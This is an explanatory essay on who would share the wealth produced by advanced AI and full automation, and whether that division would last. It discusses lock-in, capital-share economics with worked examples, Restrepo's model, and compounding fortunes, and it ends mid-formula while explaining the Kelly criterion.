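# Who shares in the wealth after advanced AI, and would the division last?

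## What would it mean for the division of AI's gains to become permanent?

Most people live on their own earnings from work or on a share of someone else's, passed on by a relative or the state. Advanced artificial intelligence could change that. If machines came to do nearly all the work, an economy might produce many times what it does now and pay out very little of it as wages. Income would then go to the machines' owners and to anyone the owners or a government chose to share it with. Economists, philosophers and people in the AI industry disagree about how few owners there would be and, separately, about whether the first division of the gains, narrow or wide, would last.

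Public discussion tends to merge the two disagreements. The phrase "permanent underclass" caught on in Silicon Valley during 2025 and 2026, and the journalist Jasmine Sun explained the idea behind it in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), an interview by the political scientist Rory Truex. On this view, class positions freeze when AI matches people, because those who already have money can rent machine labour and everybody else has nothing left to sell. The idea combines a claim about how unequal the division will be with a claim about how long it will last, and either could be right without the other.

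### Shares and living standards

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, defines "full automation" as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or at least a close substitute for it. Capital here means everything productive other than human labour, from scissors to data centres. Human labour is then unnecessary for making what people value, though some people may go on working and may even earn high wages. Because close substitutes count, full automation can arrive even if audiences always prefer a human singer, so long as buyers do not move their spending heavily towards human singers as the machine-made alternative becomes plentiful.

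Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea because it concerns only ability. It means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A world could have AGI and still be years away from full automation because it lacked enough robots, chips and power stations.

National income goes partly to workers, as pay, and partly to owners, as profit, interest and rent. Economists call the two parts the labour share and the capital share. Trammell and Patel put the historical capital share in developed countries at 20 to 40 per cent, so most income has reached people through work. Nearly every adult can do some paid work, but far fewer own much capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

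The usual measure of such gaps is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Formally, it is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If a fraction *p* of the population splits everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Trammell and Patel report 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, and they estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealth figure matches a country in which a quarter of the people split everything equally. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, so if American incomes were distributed as American wealth is now, they would be more unequal than those of any country yet measured.

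How well people would live is a separate question, because abundance, meaning a high material standard of living in absolute terms, is compatible with a tiny share of total income. For example, in an economy with an income of 100, people without capital might receive 65 as wages. If income grew fiftyfold to 5,000 and their share fell to 5 per cent, they would receive 250. That is nearly four times what they had before, although their share would be a thirteenth of what it was.

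Whether that is a good bargain depends partly on what they want to buy. Machines can produce more food, medicine and entertainment, but not more of the world's most beautiful beach, and Trammell and Patel suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up its price. Political influence may be scarce in the same way. Mint's *Why the tech world thinks the American dream is dying* (2026) reports that Elon Musk speaks of a "universal high income", which is a forecast of abundance that doesn't specify how the wealth would be divided.

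### Permanent in what sense?

A 2026 commentary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *Does AI Contribute to the Emergence of a New "Social Class"?*, treats an underclass as permanent when parents pass their loss on to their children because the family can no longer pay for schooling, health care and housing or reach the right professional contacts. This test is useful, but it tracks families, and other features of a division of wealth could also persist. Suppose a thousand families own nearly everything, and every thirty years a lottery gives each fortune to a new family. No dynasty would survive, but the Gini coefficient would stay the same, and a child born outside the thousand could expect almost nothing. Any claim that a division is permanent therefore needs to specify which feature of it would last.

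*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one. The paper gives human extinction as one example. For property, the feature might be the fraction of the world's capital that the richest thousandth owns. Lock-in would then be the event after which such an observer could predict that fraction, within a narrow range, for the far future.

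The philosopher Toby Ord had used a different test in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues point out that it is often unclear who has to be unable to make the change. For example, a council of owners might be able to vote tomorrow to give away half of everything, but pick and train its successors so that none of them ever will. It is unclear whether that division is almost impossible to change, since the council has the power to change it. The definition by uncertainty is easier to apply here, because nobody expects the vote and the division therefore counts as locked in.

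In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the term "lock-in" is misleading. It suggests a state that no one can leave, but some of the most worrying cases involve powerful people who could leave and don't want to. He calls the Finnveden definition the best he knows, but notes that it draws no sharp line, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. His own term is "persistent path-dependence". Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. It is persistent if the effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and to change the expected value of the future.

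MacAskill illustrates this with a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but it could always matter which country had won. Similarly, the distribution of wealth might depend on who owned shares in the AI companies during the decade of transition, and on who wrote the tax law, long after the companies and the law had gone.

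As Finnveden and colleagues admit, the definition by uncertainty does not distinguish a rash decision that nobody can reverse from the settled opinion of a thoughtful society that remains free to change its mind. Sources also disagree about how long lock-in must last. Finnveden and colleagues reserve "global value lock-in", in which every powerful actor's values come from a much-reduced set, for cases lasting at least millions of years. In the LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, requires only centuries. A division that held for three hundred years would seem permanent to someone worried about their grandchildren but brief to someone thinking about the settlement of space. Evidence from actual fortunes and public funds can bear on claims about centuries, but claims about millions of years have to rest mostly on argument about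 what technology would allow.

Value drift makes either kind of permanence harder to achieve. It is change over time in what people, institutions or AI systems care about, without anyone having chosen the change on reflection. It could undo even a law that guarantees everyone a share, because the law lasts only as long as whoever enforces it is willing to keep doing so. Among humans, values drift as one generation replaces another. They could drift in AI systems too. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and that new experience might shift its values if they are tangled up with everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be.

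### Four outcomes

How widely people share the gains and how long the arrangement holds are separate questions, so there are four broad possibilities.

The gains could be concentrated and stay that way. In 2250, for example, a few thousand families and trusts might own the robot factories, the power plants and the firms that design both. The founders' trust deeds would forbid the heirs to spend more than a small fraction of the return, AI managers would follow the deeds exactly, and automated police would guard the property. Everyone else would live on whatever allowance the owners set, which might be generous. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation leads to roughly this outcome by default, unless governments tax capital heavily and across borders.

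Temporary concentration of wealth has more precedent than permanent concentration. In *A Terrifying Concept Is Circulating in Silicon Valley* (2026), written for the Chinese WeChat channel Gelong, Chengbei Xugong cites an 1873 British government survey in which about 7,000 gentry and aristocratic families held some 80 per cent of the land in the British Isles. He treats the collapse of aristocratic power after the First World War as a warning to today's elites. Similarly, the owners of the leading AI companies might take most of the world's income for two generations and then lose it to a rival technology, a wealth tax or spendthrift heirs. The personal-finance writer Nick Maggiulli (2026) argues that no underclass will be permanent because no elite ever has been.

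His record comes entirely from societies that needed workers and whose rulers grew old and died. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove several causes of upheaval, including the death of leaders and the state's reliance on human soldiers. History is therefore decent evidence that concentrated wealth breaks up when those conditions hold, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after AGI.

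In a shared and lasting division, every child might receive at birth a stake in a fund that owns a large part of the machines. The holder could spend the income but could not sell the stake or borrow against it. A constitution, enforced by AI systems, would stop later governments from raiding the fund, so it would still be paying out in 2250. This outcome is good because it is stable, so lock-in can be beneficial as well as dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that liberal democracy may need some lock-in to survive in the long run.

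The remaining case, in which an equal division doesn't last, is easy to overlook because it looks like success at first. A country might hand out equal shares in its automated industries in 2060. Some families could then reinvest their dividends while others sell their shares to cover losses, until by 2150 the buyers own most of the country. Even if nobody sells, parliament might cut the dividend whenever the budget is tight, or the population might grow until each share is small. Or, after a century of value drift, a later generation might see no reason to defend equal shares.

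The same arrangement can be classified differently depending on whom one counts. A dividend that every citizen of one rich country receives for centuries is shared and lasting within that country. For the world as a whole, it may be concentrated and lasting, since Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up once their labour no longer attracts investors.

### How the question arose

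The present debate draws on two lines of thought, one from economics and one from philosophy. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock resets it. Many economists replied that he had misread the past, when accumulating capital had tended to raise wages. Philosophers approached permanence through the idea of AI lock-in, which *Here Are The Pathways* traces to Nick Bostrom in 2005. MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* gave the idea a chapter in 2022. Essays published online in December 2024 argued that owning capital would matter more after AGI. A year later Trammell and Patel joined the two lines, claiming that Piketty was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. By then, as City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*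 (2026) recounts, AI workers were joking about how many months they had left to escape the permanent underclass, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of an "underclass" in a January 2026 essay. Sun's long New York Times article that spring brought the argument to a wide public. She calls the phrase "permanent underclass" partly a meme, though, and adds in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme version. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) replied that human wants are infinite, so freed labour will always find new uses, and that the real risk is welfare schemes that discourage work.

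### How far off is full automation?

Full automation has not happened. Sun judged in May 2026 that the world was still far from it, and Al Bayan found no general jump in American unemployment clearly due to AI by early August. Forecasts differ by decades. Early in 2026, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman predicted that machines would fully automate most professional work at a computer within the next year, according to City Journal. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Trammell and Patel in January 2026, gave a median date just after 2100 for machines able to do all human work, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because Suleyman's leaves out physical work and the researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress.

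## Would full automation send nearly all income to the owners of capital?

Capital accumulation has so far tended to raise wages. A bakery with ten bakers and one oven gains a lot from a second oven, less from a third and almost nothing from a twentieth, because ten people can tend only so many. As bakeries add ovens, an extra baker becomes more valuable, so employers bid up bakers' pay while the return on ovens falls. If ovens could load and empty themselves, the twentieth oven might earn nearly as much as the second, and the owner could keep adding ovens without hiring anyone.

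The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond with 5 per cent more equipment per worker, σ is 0.5. If they respond with 20 per cent more, σ is 2. Economists often treat σ as constant and write output as

$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

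where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If competition pays every machine and worker what the last one adds to output, the capital share is

$$s_K = \frac{aK^{r}}{aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}}$$

When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so a larger *K* shrinks the numerator and the capital share falls. A larger *K* raises the capital share when σ is above 1 and leaves it unchanged when σ is exactly 1.

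Suppose the capital share starts at one third and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, with no change in technology. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *a* is one third. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and 100 to the power *r* is 0.01, so the capital share becomes 0.0033 / (0.0033 + 0.6667), or about 0.5 per cent. If σ is 2, *r* is 0.5 and 100 to the power *r* is 10, so the capital share becomes 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.67), or about 83 per cent.

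| σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | × 34 | unchanged | × 100 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in capital cuts its owners' income to about a fiftieth of what it was. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase raises output sixteenfold, so wages quadruple even though labour's share of income falls from 67 to 17 per cent.

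### A smaller share and higher pay

The table holds technology fixed, but automation changes technology, which can lower wages directly. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI that competes with workers for tasks while ordinary physical capital stays scarce. More AI lowers labour's share whenever σ between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. If α is one third, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share for any σ between 1 and 3.

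*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one particular labour share. The paper estimates that the actual share is still above that level, so further automation would raise average wages, though it could cut them in some sectors and would widen inequality because so few people own much capital. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) notes that the American labour share has been falling since the 1980s, and Trammell and Patel put the recent capital share in American non-farm business at up to 44 per cent.

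An average can also hide large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model in which better AI cuts the pay of workers it can replace, even as total output rises. Pay keeps pace with output for workers whom AI neither replaces nor needs for its own production, and rises faster than output for the people who build AI. Because labour produces the AI in this model, all income under competition is pay, so the model can't be used to test whether capital would take nearly everything. It does show how a routine coder could lose while the average worker gained.

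### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Thomas Piketty's account of ever-growing inequality holds only if σ has been above 1 for centuries. Otherwise, the rich would have driven down their own returns by saving. His evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. If σ had been below 1, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarcer, but it dipped.

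Trammell and Patel think this is far too little to outweigh the other evidence. They cite Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found very robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least for the United States. Oberfield and Raval's (2021) direct estimates for firms and industries likewise show that returns fall quickly as capital becomes more plentiful. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker have tended to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input.

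The British and French dip has several explanations. One is that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. Rognlie (2014) found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions after all, once he adjusted for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods and excluded housing. Excluding housing makes sense because a house provides shelter without anyone having to operate it.

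The estimates are strong evidence that σ has been below 1. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, because they all come from economies in which machines needed people. For example, data on how firms replaced bakers with ordinary ovens would not show what firms would do with ovens that ran themselves.

### When machines can do every task

The economist Pascual Restrepo formalizes this point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers, with robots where necessary, can eventually do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He shows that output then becomes the sum of what computers add and what people add, however tightly the economy's tasks depended on one another at the start.

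Suppose a restaurant has a machine that cooks a meal with one unit of computing power, but only people can serve, at one meal an hour each. With 100 servers and 10,000 units of computing per hour, the restaurant produces 100 meals an hour and leaves 9,900 units idle. Because spare computing is worth nothing, competition gives the servers the entire output, one meal each. Then someone invents a robot that serves a meal using 4 units. People still serve 100 meals, and the other 9,900 units now cook and serve 1,980 more, at 5 units apiece. Hiring a server saves 4 units, enough to produce 0.8 of a meal, so no employer will pay more than that. The workers get 80 meals out of 2,080, or just under 4 per cent. With a million units of computing, output passes 200,000 meals, pay is still 0.8 of a meal, and the workers' share is 0.04 per cent.

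Cooking and serving are still perfect complements, since a meal is useless without both. But computing can now do either job, so computing and labour have become perfect substitutes in total output. Workers therefore have little protection after full automation, even if σ has long been below 1.

People might still do some jobs even then. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if growth eventually stalls without more of it, or its price rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Their pay still has a ceiling, because above a certain wage it would be worth using computing power to replace them.

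In this model, labour's share of income cannot exceed human brains' share of the world's total computing power, counting both brains and computers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain and 10²¹ for all computers as of 2023. Eight billion brains would then have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. If AGI needed as much computing power as a brain, workers would still receive most income when it was invented, and the labour share would collapse only as people built vastly more chips. AI may need much less than a brain does for many jobs, which would make the collapse come sooner. Restrepo also cites a long-run possibility of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would leave labour with less than one part in 10²⁶ of income.

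In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research. Technology then improves as computing grows, and the equations imply that wages rise with it, although labour's share of income still tends to zero.

Forecasts for the next few years are much more modest. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) trace the effects of automating cognitive work up to 2030. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by then. This is compatible with Restrepo's result, which describes where an economy ends up but not when it gets there.

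### Would capital stop accumulating?

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make capital easy to substitute for labour and will raise capital's share of income. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that a rising share could settle at 60 or 70 per cent. For it to approach 100 per cent, he argues, capital must either be a perfect substitute for labour or grow for ever relative to it. Savers add capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting.

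Suppose σ is 2 and machines at first return 15 per cent a year before depreciation. If they lose 5 per cent of their value each year and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, accumulation continues only while the return is above 8 per cent. In the worked example, the return on capital falls towards a floor of one third of its starting value, here 5 per cent, so accumulation stops when capital per worker is about 11 times its original level and the capital share is about 63 per cent. Albrecht adds that AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. The return would then have to stay above about 33 per cent for accumulation to continue indefinitely.

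He is right that σ above 1 is not enough, but wrong that perfect substitution would by itself make labour worthless. The wage does not change in the last row of the table, and in Restrepo's model a worker is always worth the computing power they save. Even with perfect substitutes, the labour share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

There are two good reasons to think full automation might send nearly all income to the owners of capital. First, if robots and chip factories can build more of both without human help, the return on capital depends on how fast they can do it. A complex of factories that could reproduce itself within a year would return about 100 per cent, three times Albrecht's hurdle. Second, Albrecht's calculation omits a benefit of obsolescence. This year's chips lose value because next year's do more for the same money, so constant investment buys more capacity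 every year, and the stock of useful machinery can keep growing even if people never save more.

That depends on hardware continuing to improve. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The kinds of chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If progress stalled while robots were still slow to reproduce, Albrecht's halfway economy could last a long time. That economy would still be very different from today's, with workers receiving perhaps a third of income.

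### Work that has to be human

Thompson and colleagues use athletes as their example of work that computing cannot replace, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. A machine might run faster than any sprinter without drawing much of a crowd. People might also value having a human nurse, priest or teacher.

Such demand could support high wages. In the earlier example, the economy's income grows from 100 to 5,000. If buyers spent a tenth of the new total on human work, workers would earn 500, nearly eight times the original 65. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves a similar result for physical work. If some essential physical task can never be automated, and buyers always spend a fixed fraction of their money on what depends on it, labour keeps that fraction of income however much computing power there is.

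That proof depends on the fraction staying fixed, and nobody knows whether it would. If machine-made entertainment became almost free and people switched to it, the fraction would shrink. If they spent the savings on live performers instead, it would grow. The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here describes buyers' tastes.

Past spending gives some support to the optimists. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* observes that computers do an enormous amount of work, yet households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers and software because computing is so cheap. As people grow richer, they also shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, which employ many people. But patients have never had a choice between a human doctor and an equally good machine, so we cannot infer from past spending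 how much they were paying for the human being. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew them perfectly were available at any hour. Some people surely would, though probably fewer than say so now.

Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation rules out a rapid shift of spending towards human-made versions, so strong demand for human work would mean that full automation had not arrived. The possibility of such demand is a serious reason to doubt the premise. But audiences tend to pay for the best performers, so everyone else might share very little of the 500.

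### Bottlenecks

Even if people had no preference for human work, a few tasks that are hard to automate could keep labour scarce for decades. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls them weak links, since production often fails if any one step fails. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation has therefore moved tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, while the tasks left to people hold back total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each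 other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's simulations output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

While weak links last, the labour share could rise, as it did in the restaurant when people were the only servers. But high pay for a scarce task is also a strong reason to automate it. Trammell and Patel argue that if wages keep growing without limit, building a replacement will eventually be profitable at almost any price. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds that the work itself can speed this up. When tasks complement one another, more effort goes into those that machines do badly, and doing them generates the data from which AI learns. Wages may benefit for a while but stagnate in the long run. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect a delay in the fall of labour's share, but permanent protection would require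 a task that no amount of money or data could automate.

Thompson and colleagues point out that rare minerals, energy or land might still be bottlenecks to growth after machines had taken over all the work. Workers would gain nothing from this scarcity unless they owned these resources. Income would move from the owners of robots to the owners of resources, and labour's share would be just as small.

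### Could pay fall below the cost of living?

A positive wage can still be too low to live on. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks they overlook worse outcomes, such as people's work being worth less than the cost of feeding them. He also doubts that humans would remain the owners of capital. If AI systems could hold property and invested better than people did, nearly all income might go to capital that no human owned.

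Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not lose. Suppose one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. These workers could earn their old wages there. If markets already arrange production so that no move can raise total output, then outside the zone these workers must add at least the value of their old wages. Total wages therefore can't be lower than they were before AI.

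But the zone needs farmland, and the owners of data centres and solar farms may want the same fields. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails when people and machines compete for other scarce resources, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. That would benefit a worker who owns a field, but a tenant's rent could rise enough to cancel any gain or leave the tenant worse off.

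The argument also starts from an economy with no computing. Thompson and colleagues doubt that the same promise holds for a move from today's partial automation to full automation. In the restaurant example, the servers each earned a whole meal when machines did only the cooking, but 0.8 of a meal once machines could do everything. Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a partner who is worse at everything, can give people useful work, but it sets no minimum on what their wages will buy. The worry about subsistence therefore doesn't come only from misunderstanding that principle.

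### Would poor countries still catch up?

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. A sewing machine adds more to output where many workers have no machine than where everyone has three, so a poor country can grow quickly by importing equipment and know-how and using its workers better. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), expect this source of growth to disappear once machines can run without workers. If one country has thirty times as much capital per person as another, and robots are equally productive in both, investors have no reason to favor the poorer one. If both countries reinvest the same fraction of their income at the same return, the ratio will still be thirty to one a century later.

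Robot factories could be built anywhere, including in countries with cheap land and plenty of sunshine, but most of the income could still go to foreign owners. A foreign-owned factory in Niger could produce a great deal while residents received only land rent and whatever tax the government managed to collect. Natural resources will help some countries, as oil already helps the Gulf states attract American data centres, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources provide only about 5 per cent of worldwide income. Much of that income also leaves the countries where the resources are found. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources, for example.

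A better objection is that poor countries' catch-up might not stop soon. If weak links keep human labour scarce for fifty years, poor countries will have that long to sell it. They could also buy much cheaper medicines and machinery, so their living standards might rise quickly even if the gap with rich countries stayed the same.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht predicts a lasting gap for a different reason, unequal access to the best AI. His main concern is "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but no leading AI developer. When Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, the list included no firm or government outside the United States. Leicht fears that repeated delays of a few months would compound, and that governments that responded by shielding domestic industries from American AI would make those industries steadily less competitive.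 Japanese machines and Milanese suits would still sell, but the income from them would be a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy.

He accepts that these countries would keep growing in absolute terms and get some of the benefits. His argument also depends on the newest model keeping a large advantage over last year's. That is plausible in cyberdefence or financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly with the other's, but much less so on a farm or in a clinic, where an older model may be good enough.

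## Would the largest fortunes keep growing from one generation to the next?

If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, people's incomes would depend on how much they owned when wages stopped mattering and how fast it grew afterwards. Americans would start from very unequal positions. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth and the poorest half hold 2.3 per cent, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). The top 1 per cent's share is the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. It was 22.5 per cent in 1990, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, which also cites Piketty's estimate that it was nearly half just before the Great Depression.

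If everyone held the same mix of assets, the end of wages would make American incomes as unequal as American wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. But people hold very different mixes. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is less suited than almost any other asset to benefit from automation, because it does nothing to help produce chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and the neighbours, and the land is often worth little. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

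Automation should make companies' capital more productive, but 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of the public stock held by American households. The next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.90.

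Newer official figures are similar. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent held 50.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and the bottom half held 1.1 per cent. The Federal Reserve series for households between the median and the top tenth shows that they held 11.6 per cent, down from 17.2 per cent in 1989. By the same rough method, the Gini coefficient is 0.87. These figures also cover privately held corporations, so the fall in the top 1 per cent's share from 54 to 50.2 per cent doesn't mean that ownership of public stock has spread.

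Rising share prices have recently widened the wealth gap in the United States. The wealth of the top 0.1 per cent grew by 40 per cent in three years, twice the gain of the bottom 90 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*. A crash could reverse much of that, but the argument that fortunes will keep growing depends on compounding, which could continue without another boom in share prices.

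### Small differences, compounded

Trammell and Patel write that inequality would level off after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Every fortune would then grow by the same percentage each year, so a family a thousand times as rich as another would stay a thousand times as rich. The Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. They then consider what happens if saving rates and returns differ, while taxes stay equal and there are still no shocks.

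If some people persistently save more than others, they will eventually be among the richest. The rich have historically saved more than the poor, but the argument doesn't depend on why they did or on whether they continue to.

Suppose capital returns 20 per cent a year and each family lives entirely on that return. A family that saves 90 per cent of its income grows its fortune by 18 per cent a year, while one that saves 60 per cent grows its fortune by 12 per cent. If they start equal, the ratio between them after a century is

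$$\left(\frac{1.18}{1.12}\right)^{100} \approx 185$$

The return matters a great deal here, because it determines how much growth each family gives up by spending.

| Annual return | Ratio after 30 years | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 16 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 185 |

The family that saves less also becomes much richer. Growing at 12 per cent a year, its fortune is more than 80,000 times its original size after a century. Shortages of land, energy or materials might limit growth on that scale long before then. If the 20 per cent return lasted only forty years, the thriftier family would be about eight times as rich as the other.

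Trammell and Patel's argument depends on families saving persistently, but parents who save 90 per cent may have children who save 60. At a 20 per cent return, a family that always saved 90 per cent would, after ten generations of thirty years, be about six million times as rich as one that always saved 60. If each generation instead adopted one of the two rates at random, the gap between two families would more typically be around thirtyfold, and either could be ahead. Inequality would still grow, but families would keep changing places. The same dynasties would pull away for centuries only if something kept their heirs saving at high rates.

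### Who gets the best returns?

Large investors can pay for better advice and reach investments that small ones cannot. Piketty's evidence comes from American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned an average of 10.2 per cent a year after inflation and costs, while endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. If both groups had reinvested everything, that difference alone would have tripled the ratio of their sizes in thirty years.

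Private companies may be a more lasting source of unequal returns. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. While such a firm is private, its gains go mainly to the founders, early employees and private investors. Ordinary savers get some of the gains through listed companies that own part of the firm, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

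They expect the rise to continue. More of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and publishing the details would help its rivals. A large investor can send experts to examine the technology in private, so it will pay more than a small saver who has to guess. And if a few people eventually owned nearly everything, a firm would have little reason to bear the costs of a stock-market listing to raise money from everyone else.

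Their example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. That example is out of date, because SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, listed its shares in 2026. The public can buy into a leading AI business, but only after years of growth that went to private investors. AI could also narrow the gap by making it cheaper to value obscure technology or by pooling many small savings accounts into one large investor. Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap completely. Even a small gap in returns would matter over a century. If two equally rich families both saved 80 per cent of their returns, and one earned 22 per cent a year instead of 20, it would be about four times as rich as the other after 100 years.

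New companies also create new rich people. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) reports that only 34 names from *Forbes* magazine's first annual list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, were on the 2014 list. People who dropped off had not necessarily become poor. Some had died, and the entry threshold had risen from $75 million to $1.55 billion, so a fortune at the bottom of the first list had to grow by almost 10 per cent a year, after tax, gifts and spending, to stay on. But most of the newcomers were not heirs. *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth among the Richest Americans* (Kaplan and Rauh, 2013) reports that the proportion of people on the list who were the first in their family to run their business rose from 40 per cent in 1982 to 69 per cent in 2011.

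Founders have been able to join the richest because investors in a new idea have to leave a large share of it to the person who had it. After full automation, an AI system could find the idea and run the firm, and the system's owner would keep both the founder's share and the investor's. The turnover on the *Forbes* list is therefore poor evidence that new fortunes would keep overtaking old ones. It may be better evidence about the transition, when the founders of AI companies could overtake today's richest families shortly before founding a company stopped being a way to join the richest.

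### Investors who take the right amount of risk

Attitudes to risk would also affect who owned the future. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that doubles the money staked 60 per cent of the time and loses it 40 per cent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but the first loss is ruinous. The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly proposed a rule in 1956 for choosing the stake. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which for this bet means choosing the fraction *f* that maximises

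$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

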